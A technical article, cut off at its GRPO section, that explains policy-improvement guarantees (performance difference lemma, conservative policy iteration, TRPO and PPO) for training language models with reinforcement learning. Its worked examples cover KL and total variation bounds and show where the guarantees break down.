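# Trust-region guarantees for KL-regularised GRPO and their limits for language-model agents

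## What are policies, rewards and divergences when the learner is a language model?

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for training language models. Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. Both algorithms repeat the same cycle. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts, a program or a second model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek-R1, one of the first open-weight models to reason at length before answering, was trained with GRPO using rewards for correct answers.

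Such an update relies on scores for responses that the old parameters produced, and nobody has scored the responses that the new parameters will produce. The usual reason to expect the model to improve anyway is a theorem that if the new model stays close enough to the one that wrote the responses, its expected score cannot fall by more than a computable amount. This reason can fail because the responses may be so long that the computable amount exceeds any possible score, the update may not stay close, or the score may measure the wrong thing. Checking for these failures requires exact definitions of score and closeness, and some care about which model wrote which responses.

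### Text generation as a decision process

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Lambert's (2026) textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as its first example. The state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target.

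A language model fits the same scheme, as Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out. The state s_t is the prompt x together with all the tokens (words or fragments of words) written so far. The action is the next token, y_t. The policy π is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Appending the token gives the next state, and the episode ends when the model emits an end-of-sequence token or hits a length limit. One complete response is a rollout, and its number of tokens is the horizon, T. The probability of the whole response is a product:

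π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) · π(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · π(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

A language model can reach a given stretch of text by only one route, because the state contains its own history, whereas the thermostat's room returns to 65 degrees many times a day and by many routes. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the states as a tree in which each token selects a branch and so determines which states can follow. The probability of reaching a state is therefore the product of the probabilities of the tokens in it. Changing the policy's token probabilities early in a response also changes which states it is likely to reach thousands of tokens later.

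The reward also differs, because every token earns zero except the last, which earns the full score R(x, y). Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, partly to keep infinite sums finite. A response always ends, so *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sets the discount factor to 1, which removes discounting.

The source of the score depends on the task. If a prompt asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, somebody has to judge how clear and helpful the response is, and developers usually train a separate reward model to imitate human preferences. Other tasks allow a verifiable reward, a score that a program computes. In Lambert's arithmetic example, the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with 77, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.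 It does not check the working, so a response with faulty reasoning still gets 1 if its final answer is 77. In Lambert's coding example, the task is to write a function that returns the n-th Fibonacci number. Unit tests run the model's code and check that it returns 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 55 for n = 10. The reward is 1 only if all the tests pass, though some developers give partial credit. Such rewards are sparse, since a response of ten thousand tokens may receive a single bit of feedback.

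One can also treat the whole response as a single action, so that the horizon T is 1 and the number of possible actions is astronomically large. Lambert calls this the bandit view, and calls treating each token as an action the token-level view. The model is the same in both, but T appears in the guarantees, so it matters what each author uses T to count. Here, T counts tokens unless noted otherwise.

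An agent that uses tools needs a larger state. In *Agent-R1* (2025), the context also holds earlier turns and what the environment returned after each one. *ProgAgent* (2026) splits the state into this interaction history and an environment part, made up of databases, files and executable tools, which the agent sees only through observations. The result of a search or a test run enters the text as tokens that the policy did not choose, and *RLFactory* (2025) leaves these tokens out of the training loss. The reward can stay as sparse as before. *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a typical reward for question answering with tools, which is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the known one and 0 otherwise.

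### Expected reward, value and advantage

The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected reward,

J(π) = E[R(x, y)],

where the prompt x comes from the training set and the response y from the policy. With a 0-or-1 reward, J is simply the success rate.

Three further definitions break J down by position in the text. The value V(s) of a state is the expected reward if the policy carries on from there. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the next token is a and the policy carries on after that. The advantage is their difference:

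A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

All three belong to a particular policy, since "carries on" means that this policy writes the rest.

Suppose a model answering the prime-number prompt has written "The primes below 20 are", and 60 percent of its continuations from here end in the right answer. The value of this state is then 0.6. The next token is "2" with probability 0.8 and "1", a common mistake, with probability 0.2. The success rate is 0.7 after "2" and 0.2 after "1", so the advantages of these tokens are +0.1 and −0.4. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, the advantages sum to zero (0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0). They always do, because a token's advantage is the success rate after that token minus the policy's average success rate from the same state.

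Appending a token is deterministic and no reward arrives before the end, so a token's advantage is the change it makes in the chance of success. Over a whole response, these changes telescope to R(x, y) − V(x). If a prompt has value 0.6, the advantages total 0.4 for a correct response and −0.6 for a wrong one. Only R is observed during training, however, not the change at each token. Han and Hu point out that computing each token's advantage would require a learned estimate of the value of every partial response, and such an estimate is difficult to obtain.

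### Three policies, and who wrote the data

An update involves at least three policies. The sampling policy, π_old, generated the responses. The trained policy, π_θ, has the parameters θ that the algorithm is changing. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model, usually from the start of reinforcement learning, and is used to keep the trained policy from moving too far from a model that already writes sensible text. Some papers call the sampling policy the "behaviour policy" or "rollout policy", and the trained policy the "target policy".

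The sampling and trained policies meet in the probability ratio,

r_t = π_θ(y_t | s_t) / π_old(y_t | s_t).

Suppose an update moves the model in the example from 0.8 to 0.88 on "2" and from 0.2 to 0.12 on "1". The ratios are 1.1 and 0.6. Importance sampling uses these ratios to reweight old samples so that they stand in for new ones. The average of r_t × A over tokens sampled from the sampling policy is 0.8 × 1.1 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.04. This equals the average advantage of tokens drawn from the trained policy in the same state, so we can calculate that average without generating new text. The method requires the sampling policy to give nonzero probability to every token that the trained policy might generate.

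The ratio for a single token also corrects only for the choice of token in a state, not for the probability of reaching that state. Correcting for both requires multiplying the ratios of all tokens up to and including the current one, and such products are hard to control. If every token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000. Han and Hu note that over long agent episodes the ratio for a whole sequence can span several orders of magnitude, so a few samples dominate the average.

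Data are on-policy if the policy being trained generated them, and off-policy if another policy did. When training starts on a fresh batch, π_θ and π_old are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the data are on-policy. After one gradient step, the data are off-policy. Many runs still take several steps per batch because generating text takes a lot of compute. Lambert reports 4 passes for the smaller Tülu 3 models and 16 steps for DAPO, a GRPO variant. The incentive to train off-policy is stronger for reasoning models, because their answers can take 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens and a system that waits for the slowest response leaves most of its hardware idle. Many systems therefore generate and train at the same time, and some rollouts come from a policy that is already several updates old. A rollout's staleness is the number of updates between the policy that generated it and the policy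 being trained on it.

A less obvious source of off-policy data is the training-inference mismatch. Training systems typically generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and the two can give different probabilities for the same token even when the parameters are identical. Strictly, the sampling policy is defined by the probabilities the generating software computed, so perfectly on-policy data hardly exist in practice. Lambert notes that recent empirical results with language models therefore tend to fall slightly outside what the proofs cover.

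### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Two measures of the difference between policies recur throughout the theory. The total variation distance (TV) between distributions p and q is half the summed absolute difference,

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

and it equals the largest amount by which the two can disagree about the probability of any event. It runs from 0 to 1 and does not depend on order. In the example, 0.08 of probability moved from "1" to "2", and the TV is 0.08. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the same quantity in terms of ratios: it is half the average of |r_t − 1| over tokens from the sampling policy. Here that gives ½ × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4), which is again 0.08.

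The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the expected log-ratio of the two distributions,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)],

with the average taken under the first argument. It is zero only when the two are identical, but it is not a true distance, because the order matters. Let the sampling policy again give 0.8 and 0.2 to the two tokens, and let a much larger update take the trained policy to 0.99 and 0.01. In natural logarithms, KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) is 0.43, while KL(π_θ ‖ π_old) is 0.18. If the trained policy drops "1" altogether, the first becomes infinite, since the sampling policy still writes a token that the trained policy considers impossible. The second only rises to 0.22, and the TV to 0.2.

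A statement about "the KL" is incomplete unless it gives both distributions and their order, which people in this field often leave out. The phrase may refer to the divergence between the trained policy and the sampling policy, which measures the size of the current update, or between the trained policy and the reference model, which measures how far the whole run has drifted. Lambert treats these as two separate kinds of regularization. A thousand tiny updates can take a policy very far from the reference model, and a policy close to the reference model may still have just taken a large step. The usual training penalty is KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), which grows when the trained policy favours text to which the reference model assigns low probability. The improvement theorem concerns π_old and does not involve the reference model. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li,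 Liu and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses KL(π_old ‖ π_θ).

Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV(p, q)² ≤ ½ KL(p ‖ q)

A KL of 0.0001 at some token thus guarantees a TV of at most about 0.007, meaning that at most about 0.7 percent of the probability has moved. Since TV is symmetric, the inequality holds for either order of the KL. However, a small TV does not guarantee a small KL. If an update removes a token that had probability 0.001, the TV between the old and new policies can be only 0.001, but the KL is infinite in one direction.

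KL has one property that makes it especially convenient for text. The probability of a response is a product over tokens, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the divergence between whole responses therefore splits into token-level pieces. This is the chain rule:

KL(π_old(y | x) ‖ π_θ(y | x)) = E [ Σ_t KL(π_old(· | s_t) ‖ π_θ(· | s_t)) ],

where the expectation is over responses that the sampling policy writes. With a KL of 0.0001 at each of 1,000 tokens, the KL between whole responses is 0.1, and by Pinsker's inequality their TV is at most 0.22. Two policies that are nearly indistinguishable at every single token may thus differ noticeably in the responses they produce. TV obeys no such equation. One can add up the token-level distances to get a ceiling, but 1,000 times 0.007 is 7, and a TV never exceeds 1 in any case.

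The expectation in the chain rule can also hide a large divergence that occurs only after rare text. Li and colleagues construct a case in which the two policies agree everywhere except after one unusual stretch of text, where the KL between them is 1. If the sampling policy produces that text once in 10,000 responses, the KL between whole responses is 0.0001, and an engineer who monitors only that figure will miss the difference.

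## Why does a small enough policy change guarantee improvement?

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the performance difference lemma, an exact formula for the difference in expected reward between two policies. Proofs of the guarantees for small updates all start from this lemma, replace the one part that cannot be computed from old data, and bound the resulting error.

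### The performance difference lemma

Call the sampling policy π_old the old policy and the trained policy π_θ the new one, and let V_old and A_old be the old policy's values and advantages. For text, the lemma is

J(π_θ) − J(π_old) = E_{y ∼ π_θ} [ Σ_t A_old(s_t, y_t) ].

The new policy's gain, J(π_θ) − J(π_old), equals the sum of the old policy's advantages along a response, averaged over responses sampled from the new policy. Over any complete response, these advantages telescope to R(x, y) − V_old(x), whichever policy generated the response, because V_old is a fixed function of the text. Averaged over prompts and the new policy's responses, R(x, y) becomes J(π_θ) and V_old(x) becomes J(π_old).

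To illustrate the lemma, suppose a response has two tokens and earns a reward of 1 only if both are right. The old policy gets each token right with probability 0.5, and the new policy with probability 0.6. The success rate rises from 0.25 to 0.36, a gain of 0.11.

The old policy's chance of success is 0.25 at the start, 0.5 after a right first token and 0 after a wrong one, so the first token's advantages are +0.25 and −0.25. After a right first token, the second token's advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. After a wrong first token, the second token can't change the outcome, so its advantages are zero. The new policy's average advantage is 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05 at the first position and 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10 after a right first token. It reaches that second state with probability 0.6, so the lemma gives an improvement of 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.11, which matches the actual difference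 in success rates, 0.36 − 0.25.

If the new policy's average advantage is zero or positive in every state, J cannot fall, however large the change. Classical policy iteration relies on this when it picks the best action in every state. But Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that when advantages are estimated and the policy is a neural network, some states with a negative average advantage are usually unavoidable. Whether the update helps then depends on how often the new policy visits those states and how often it visits states with a positive average, and measuring that requires responses sampled from the new policy.

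### The surrogate

The remedy is to use the old policy's states in place of the new policy's. This gives the surrogate objective, written here as a gain over the old policy:

L(π_θ) = E_{y ∼ π_old} [ Σ_t r_t A_old(s_t, y_t) ].

Old responses are enough to estimate L, but the ratio r_t doesn't correct for the new policy's different chance of reaching each state. In the example, the old policy reaches the second state with probability 0.5, so the surrogate is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. This is 0.01 less than the true improvement because the new policy reaches the second state with probability 0.6 and gains 0.10 there, which adds (0.6 − 0.5) × 0.10 = 0.01.

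The surrogate's error is negligible for small policy changes. If the new policy gets each token right with probability 0.5 + δ, the true gain is (0.5 + δ)² − 0.25 = δ + δ², while the surrogate is exactly δ. At δ = 0 both are zero and both have slope 1. This match in value and slope at the old policy holds for any differentiable policy. The true gain is a sum over states of the probability of visiting the state times the new policy's average advantage there. By the product rule, a change in the visiting probability enters the slope multiplied by that average advantage, which is zero in every state at the old policy. The surrogate therefore omits no first-order term when it ignores this change.

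The surrogate can have the wrong sign when the policy change is large. For example, suppose a new policy always gets the first token right but gets the second right only 10 percent of the time. The surrogate is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.05, which indicates an improvement, but the true success rate falls from 0.25 to 0.10. The surrogate halves the 0.4 loss at the second token because the old policy reached that state only half the time, but the new policy reaches it on every response.

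Because the slopes of L and J match, a small enough step in a direction that raises L also raises J. The matching slopes do not determine how small the step must be.

### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford answered this question for one kind of update. They were concerned about greedy updates, in which the agent estimates values and then switches completely to the actions that look best. If the value estimates are off by up to e, a greedy update can lower performance by as much as 2γe/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Their results assume discounted rewards, so a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k. The rough horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

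Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, changes the policy only partly. Given a candidate π′ that looks better, the new policy is the mixture

π_new = (1 − α) π_old + α π′.

At each step, the agent follows the candidate policy with probability α and its old policy otherwise. The two-token example is an update of this kind with α = 0.2. The old policy writes the right token half the time and the candidate always writes it, so the mixture writes it with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

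Let 𝔸 be the candidate's average advantage over the states the old policy visits, and let ε′ be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the candidate's average advantage in a state. Kakade and Langford also multiply all values by 1 − γ, which keeps them between 0 and the largest single-step reward R. They then prove that

J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ α/(1 − γ) · [ 𝔸 − 2αγε′ / (1 − γ(1 − α)) ].

The first term, the surrogate, grows in proportion to α, while the penalty grows roughly as α². Until the agent first takes an action from the candidate, it visits the same states the old policy would have visited, so the surrogate is exact. The penalty is roughly quadratic because an error at step t requires at least one earlier action from the candidate, which has probability 1 − (1 − α)^t, and another at step t, which has probability α.

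The gain grows linearly with α and the penalty quadratically, so a small enough α always gives a net improvement if 𝔸 is positive. Choosing α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(4R) guarantees an improvement of at least 𝔸²/(8R). These steps can be very small. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and a candidate whose average advantage is 0.1, α is 0.00025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

### From mixtures to any two policies

Nobody trains neural networks by mixing them. After a thousand updates the agent would be choosing at random among a thousand and one networks. Schulman and colleagues removed the restriction by replacing the mixing weight with a distance between the policies. Let

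α = max_s TV(π_old(· | s), π_θ(· | s)),

the largest total variation distance in any state, and let ε = max |A_old(s, a)|, the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The theorem, which the paper states for costs and which reads as follows for rewards, is

J(π_θ) − J(π_old) ≥ L(π_θ) − 4εγα² / (1 − γ)².

The proof uses a coupling, a way of drawing from two distributions with shared randomness so that the draws agree as often as possible. If the TV between the distributions is α, the draws can be made to agree with probability 1 − α. In the two-token example, both policies can use the same random number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The old policy writes the right token if u is below 0.5, and the new policy writes it if u is below 0.6. Each policy still writes each token with its original probability, and the two disagree only if u falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens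 with probability 0.1, their TV.

Start with a single state. Write Ā(s) for the new policy's average advantage in s, measured by A_old. The old policy's own average is zero, so Ā(s) equals the average of A_old(s, new action) − A_old(s, old action) over coupled pairs. Whenever the two actions agree, the difference is zero. They disagree with probability at most α, and then the difference is at most 2ε, which gives

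|Ā(s)| ≤ 2αε.

In the example ε is 0.5 and α is 0.1, so the limit is 0.10, exactly the average advantage in the second state.

If both policies run from the same start with the same random numbers, they stay in the same state as long as they choose the same actions. The probability that they have agreed on every action after t steps is at least (1 − α)^t, so the probability that they are in different states is at most 1 − (1 − α)^t, which never exceeds αt.

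Now compare the average of Ā over the new policy's states at step t with its average over the old policy's states. Runs that have not separated contribute equally to both. On the rest, Ā is at most 2αε in size under either policy, so the two averages differ by at most 4αε. The surrogate's error at step t is therefore at most

4αε · [1 − (1 − α)^t].

In the example, one step precedes the second token, and the limit on the error is 4 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02. The surrogate gain of 0.10 therefore guarantees a true gain of at least 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. The actual error was 0.01.

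Finally, weighting the error at each step by γ^t and summing gives 4α²γε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α))], and dropping the α in the denominator gives the theorem. The α² term arises for the same reason as in conservative policy iteration, because the policies must disagree once to reach a different state and again to act differently there. Halving the distance α cuts the penalty to a quarter but the surrogate gain only to about half.

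Schulman and colleagues also give a proof by perturbation theory that uses no coupling. It expands the new policy's expected visits to each state in powers of the change in transition probabilities. The first-order term is the surrogate. The remainder contains the change twice, each time with a size of at most 2α, so the constant is again 4. It also contains two factors of 1/(1 − γ), which account for how long a deviation can persist.

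The denominator is zero at γ = 1, the usual setting for text, so Qi and colleagues derive separate bounds in terms of the response length T.

### Why the constant is sometimes 2

The same theorem appears with a constant of 4 in some papers and 2 in others. The smaller constant sometimes, but not always, has a harmless explanation.

The harmless one is Pinsker's inequality. To turn their TV bound into a KL bound, Schulman and colleagues use TV² ≤ KL, which is true but loose. With the constant from their proof, the penalty becomes

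4εγ / (1 − γ)² · max_s KL(π_old(· | s) ‖ π_θ(· | s)).

Pinsker's inequality, TV² ≤ ½ KL, reduces the constant from 4 in the TV version of the bound to 2 in the KL version. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps 4 for TV and uses Pinsker's inequality for KL. It also extends the bound to other divergences by finding, for each one, the largest constant c for which the divergence is always at least c·TV².

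A second cause is the definition of ε. Kakade and Langford's constant is 2, but their ε′ is the candidate's average advantage in a state rather than the advantage of a single action. For general policies, the step |Ā(s)| ≤ 2αε adds another factor of 2. One version of the trust-region paper has 2 in its main text, carried over from the mixture bound, and 4 at the end of its appendix proof. Qi and colleagues give 2 for the TV version but define ε as the largest single-action advantage.

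With that definition of ε, the constant 2 is too small, as a two-state example shows. In state F, the old policy chooses with equal probability between actions with advantages +1 and −1. The new policy moves 1 percent of probability from the bad action to a third one, which the old policy almost never takes. This third action also has advantage +1, but it leads permanently to state G. In G, the old policy again chooses evenly between a good and a bad action, and the new policy moves 1 percent of probability to the bad one. At γ = 0.9, the surrogate overstates the gain by about 0.033. The bound allows an error of 0.036 with the constant 4, but only 0.018 with the constant 2. The constant 2 is correct if ε is instead the largest gap between the advantages of two actions in the same state, which is 2 in this example. When a response is scored 0 or 1 at the end, this gap never exceeds 1, so the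 mistake matters little in practice.

### Why maximising the penalised surrogate cannot lower J

Subtract the penalty from the surrogate and call the result M:

M(π_θ) = L(π_θ) − C · max_s TV(π_old(· | s), π_θ(· | s))², with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)².

The theorem guarantees that the true gain J(π_θ) − J(π_old) is at least M(π_θ). Both L and the penalty are zero at the old policy, so M(π_old) = 0. Any policy that maximises M therefore has M ≥ 0, and its true gain is also at least zero. Repeating the procedure, recomputing the advantages each time, produces a sequence of policies whose expected reward never falls.

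Schulman and colleagues classify this as a minorise-maximise algorithm. Such an algorithm builds a function that never exceeds the true objective and equals it at the current point, maximises that function, then repeats from the new point. The maximisation need not be exact, because any policy with M above zero is guaranteed to be an improvement. The policy class does not have to be rich either. Achiam (2016) notes in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* that the old policy is always available and has value zero, so the argument works for any neural network architecture.

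To apply the procedure to the two-token example, suppose every permitted policy gives a right token the same probability at both positions. If that probability rises by δ, the surrogate is δ and the two-step version of the penalty is 4 × 0.5 × δ² = 2δ². The difference δ − 2δ² is largest at δ = 0.25, where it guarantees a gain of 0.125. The true gain is 0.3125, because the success rate rises from 0.25 to 0.75² = 0.5625. In the next round the advantages change, so the surrogate is 1.5δ, the largest absolute advantage is 0.75, and the penalty is 3δ². The maximum is again at δ = 0.25, which raises the probability of a right token to 1 at both positions.

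The example reached the optimal policy in two rounds because it had only two tokens and known advantages. In general, the argument shows only that J does not fall. Improvement could be negligible over many rounds, or it could stop at a policy far from the best.

### Averaging over states

The theorem's distance is a maximum over all states, including states that neither policy ever reaches in practice, so one cannot estimate it from samples. It can also be far too strict, because two policies that differ only after one very rare stretch of text get the same penalty as two that differ by that much everywhere.

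Achiam replaced the maximum distance with an average, and Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, made the result the basis of an algorithm for training under safety constraints. Let d_old be the distribution of states the old policy visits, with later steps discounted. Then

J(π_θ) − J(π_old) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) · E_{s ∼ d_old} [ Ā(s) − (2γε′/(1 − γ)) · TV(π_old(· | s), π_θ(· | s)) ],

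where ε′ is now the largest absolute value of Ā(s) in any state. The first part is once more the surrogate. The average in the penalty runs over states from the old policy, so the responses already collected can estimate it.

The proof bounds how far the distribution of visited states can shift. At each step, the new policy diverts a share of probability equal to the total variation distance (TV) between the two policies, averaged over the states the old policy visits. That share can stay diverted for the rest of the episode, about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The summed absolute difference between the two state distributions is therefore at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average TV. Multiplying this bound by the largest |Ā(s)| bounds the surrogate's error.

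This penalty has one explicit factor of the distance, but ε′ also shrinks as the distance does, so the penalty is still quadratic, as it was with α². By the coupling argument, ε′ is at most twice the maximum TV times the largest single advantage, and substituting this bound gives a quadratic penalty with the constant 4. Averaging has removed only one of the two maxima, because ε′ is still a maximum over every state. Achiam suggests using either a worst-case value for ε′, which may make the steps too small, or a sensible guess, which may let performance drop.

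With the average version one can also analyse updates that maximise the surrogate subject to a limit κ on the average KL, with no penalty, which is closer to what TRPO does in practice. The old policy satisfies the limit and has surrogate zero, so the chosen policy's surrogate is at least zero. Pinsker's inequality then limits the possible loss:

J(π_θ) − J(π_old) ≥ −√(2κ) · γε′ / (1 − γ)².

Achiam derives this bound for KL(π_old ‖ π_θ), and Achiam and colleagues derive it for KL(π_θ ‖ π_old). Either order works because TV is symmetric. The result is weaker than the one for the penalised surrogate because it permits a limited decline, and that limit can be large. Achiam and colleagues ran their robot simulations with γ = 0.995 and κ = 0.01, for which the possible loss is about 5,600 times ε′. If the reward at each step lay between 0 and 1, no policy could lose more than 200 in total, so the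 guarantee would be informative only if ε′ were below about 0.036.

### What the theorem assumes

The promise that J never falls depends on four conditions.

The advantages must be exact. Schulman and colleagues assume this explicitly, and Achiam derives the extra penalty when they are not. If the estimated advantages in a state are off by up to c, the penalty for that state grows by 2c times the TV there. Suppose that in the two-token example the estimates are off by up to 0.2 and yield a surrogate of 0.10. With a TV of 0.1, the errors may account for 0.04 at each position, or 0.08 in all. Together with the 0.02 for shifted states, this cancels the whole gain, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. A small enough step always brings the error from shifted states below the gain, because that error shrinks with the square of the step. The error from wrong advantages shrinks only in proportion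 to the step, as the gain does, so a smaller step helps little and may never bring this error below the gain.

The guarantee requires the distance between the old and new policies to be small in every state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible responses of 1,000 tokens, and a batch samples only a few thousand of them. The version that uses the average distance relaxes this condition, but its ε′ still depends on states that were never sampled.

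The environment and the reward must stay the same when the policy changes. The lemma's telescoping sum uses one value function for responses from both policies, and the coupling requires the same action in the same state to have the same distribution of outcomes. Plain text generation meets the coupling condition automatically, because appending a token always has the same result. The guarantee fails if the grading program changes between the old policy's responses and the new policy's, or if a tool starts returning different results.

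Finally, the update must bring the penalised surrogate to zero or above. The theorem compares two given policies but doesn't provide a way to find the better one. A gradient step that is too long, or an unrepresentative batch, can produce a policy whose true M is negative. Kakade and Langford's algorithm checks for this before each update. It draws enough samples to estimate the candidate's average advantage to within a third of a chosen tolerance τ, and stops if the estimate is below two thirds of τ. With high probability, every update is then an improvement, and the algorithm stops after at most 72R²/τ² rounds. For R = 1 and τ = 0.1, that is 7,200 rounds, each with fresh samples.

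## How do TRPO, PPO and GRPO depart from the theorem?

The theorem's procedure is to maximise the surrogate minus a penalty on the largest divergence in any state, recompute the advantages, and repeat. Nobody trains large neural networks this way. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO and GRPO all keep the surrogate but replace most of the rest with steps that need less computation.

### TRPO: a limit in place of the penalty

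The main obstacle is the size of the penalty. Its coefficient in the KL form of the theorem is C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)², or 39,600 for γ = 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1. Suppose an update has KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) = 0.01 in every state. By Pinsker's inequality, the TV is then at most 0.071, so the new policy's average advantage in any state is at most 0.14. The surrogate sums this over roughly 100 discounted steps, so it is at most about 14, while the penalty is 396.

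The same arithmetic shows that the penalty outweighs the largest conceivable surrogate gain for any KL above about 0.000013.

TRPO, the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues built on their theorem, drops the penalty and sets a limit δ on the average divergence:

maximise L(π_θ) subject to E_{s ∼ π_old} [KL(π_old(· | s) ‖ π_θ(· | s))] ≤ δ.

"Trust Region Policy Optimization" reports that it was hard to choose a smaller penalty coefficient that worked robustly, whereas a KL limit of δ = 0.01 worked in all its experiments. The limit fixes how far the policy may move, while the step that a given coefficient produces also depends on the scale of the advantages. However, using the limit means that J is no longer guaranteed never to fall, and Achiam's bound only limits how far it can fall.

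The limit also applies to the average KL over visited states rather than the maximum over all states, because limiting the maximum would require a separate constraint for every state, which is impractical. Schulman and colleagues could compare the two versions only on cart-pole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with a policy of six parameters. The version with the maximum learned somewhat more slowly. They concluded that the average has a similar effect, but a test this small is weak evidence for a network with billions of parameters.

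The theorem uses exact advantages, but the algorithms estimate them from samples. TRPO runs the policy and estimates an action's value from the discounted rewards that follow it. A variant called "vine" tries several actions from the same state, which gives less noisy estimates but requires many more simulated steps and a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

Even the constrained problem is too hard to solve exactly, so TRPO approximates it. Near the old parameters, the surrogate is roughly linear in the parameter change Δ, with gradient g, and the average KL is roughly ½ΔᵀFΔ. The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the policy's probabilities. Under these approximations, the best step points along the natural gradient, F⁻¹g, which moves further in directions that barely affect the policy. TRPO scales this step until the approximate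 KL equals δ.

A line search then computes the actual surrogate and average KL on the batch, and shrinks the step until the surrogate improves and the KL is within the limit. Without this check, Schulman and colleagues occasionally saw steps that severely degraded performance. The line search comes closer than anything in PPO or GRPO to testing an update before adopting it, although it tests the sampled surrogate rather than J.

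### PPO: clipped ratios

TRPO's natural-gradient step is complicated, and it does not work with networks that use dropout or share parameters between the policy and the value estimate. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, sought similar reliability from ordinary gradient steps. PPO collects a batch, takes several passes over it in small pieces called minibatches, and maximises

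L_clip(π_θ) = E [ min( r_t Â_t, clip(r_t, 1 − ε_clip, 1 + ε_clip) Â_t ) ].

Here Â_t is the estimated advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. The clipping range ε_clip, typically 0.2, has nothing to do with the ε in the theorem. Inside the range, the objective is the ordinary surrogate. Outside it, the gradient depends on the sign of the advantage:

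| Advantage | Ratio | Term in the objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1 + ε_clip | (1 + ε_clip)Â, a constant | Zero |
| Positive | Below 1 − ε_clip | rÂ | Raises the token's probability |
| Negative | Below 1 − ε_clip | (1 − ε_clip)Â, a constant | Zero |
| Negative | Above 1 + ε_clip | rÂ | Lowers the token's probability |

For example, suppose the clip range is 0.2 and a token with advantage +1 has reached a ratio of 1.5. The minimum of 1.5 and 1.2 is 1.2, and a small change in the ratio does not alter it, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. If the ratio is 0.5, the minimum of 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.5, and the gradient still pushes the token's probability back up. Clipping thus removes a token's gradient once its ratio has moved far enough in the direction that improves the objective, but keeps the gradient that reverses a harmful change. It does not bound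 the ratio, because updates driven by other tokens can still move it.

The PPO paper describes this objective as a pessimistic estimate of the policy's performance. Taking the minimum can only lower each term, so L_clip never exceeds the sampled surrogate. But it can exceed the true gain, because the surrogate can. In the earlier two-token task, the old policy gets each token right half the time, and only two right tokens earn the reward. Suppose the new policy gets the first token right with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. Every ratio is then 0.8 or 1.2, so clipping at 0.2 changes nothing, and the objective is 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0. Yet the success rate falls from 0.25 to 0.24. The theorem's penalised surrogate is −0.02, which is below the true change of −0.01.

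Schulman and colleagues also tried a method closer to the theorem. It subtracts β times the average KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) from the surrogate and adjusts β after every update. It halves β if the measured KL is below the target divided by 1.5, and doubles β if the KL is above 1.5 times the target. The new coefficient applies only to the next update, so the method does not undo a step that went too far.

They compared the options on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result on each task:

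| Method | Best setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | ε_clip = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | Target 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 3 | 0.72 |
| No clipping or penalty | – | −0.39 |

The unrestrained version's negative score is due to one task, on which it did far worse than a random policy. Some restraint clearly mattered, but the ranking of the restraints is based on only 21 short runs per setting with very small networks. The best fixed coefficient, 3, is also far below the theoretical one. PPO averages over time steps where the theorem sums over them, which divides C by 100 at γ = 0.99, but C is still 396 if the largest advantage is 1.

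### GRPO: the same objective without a value model

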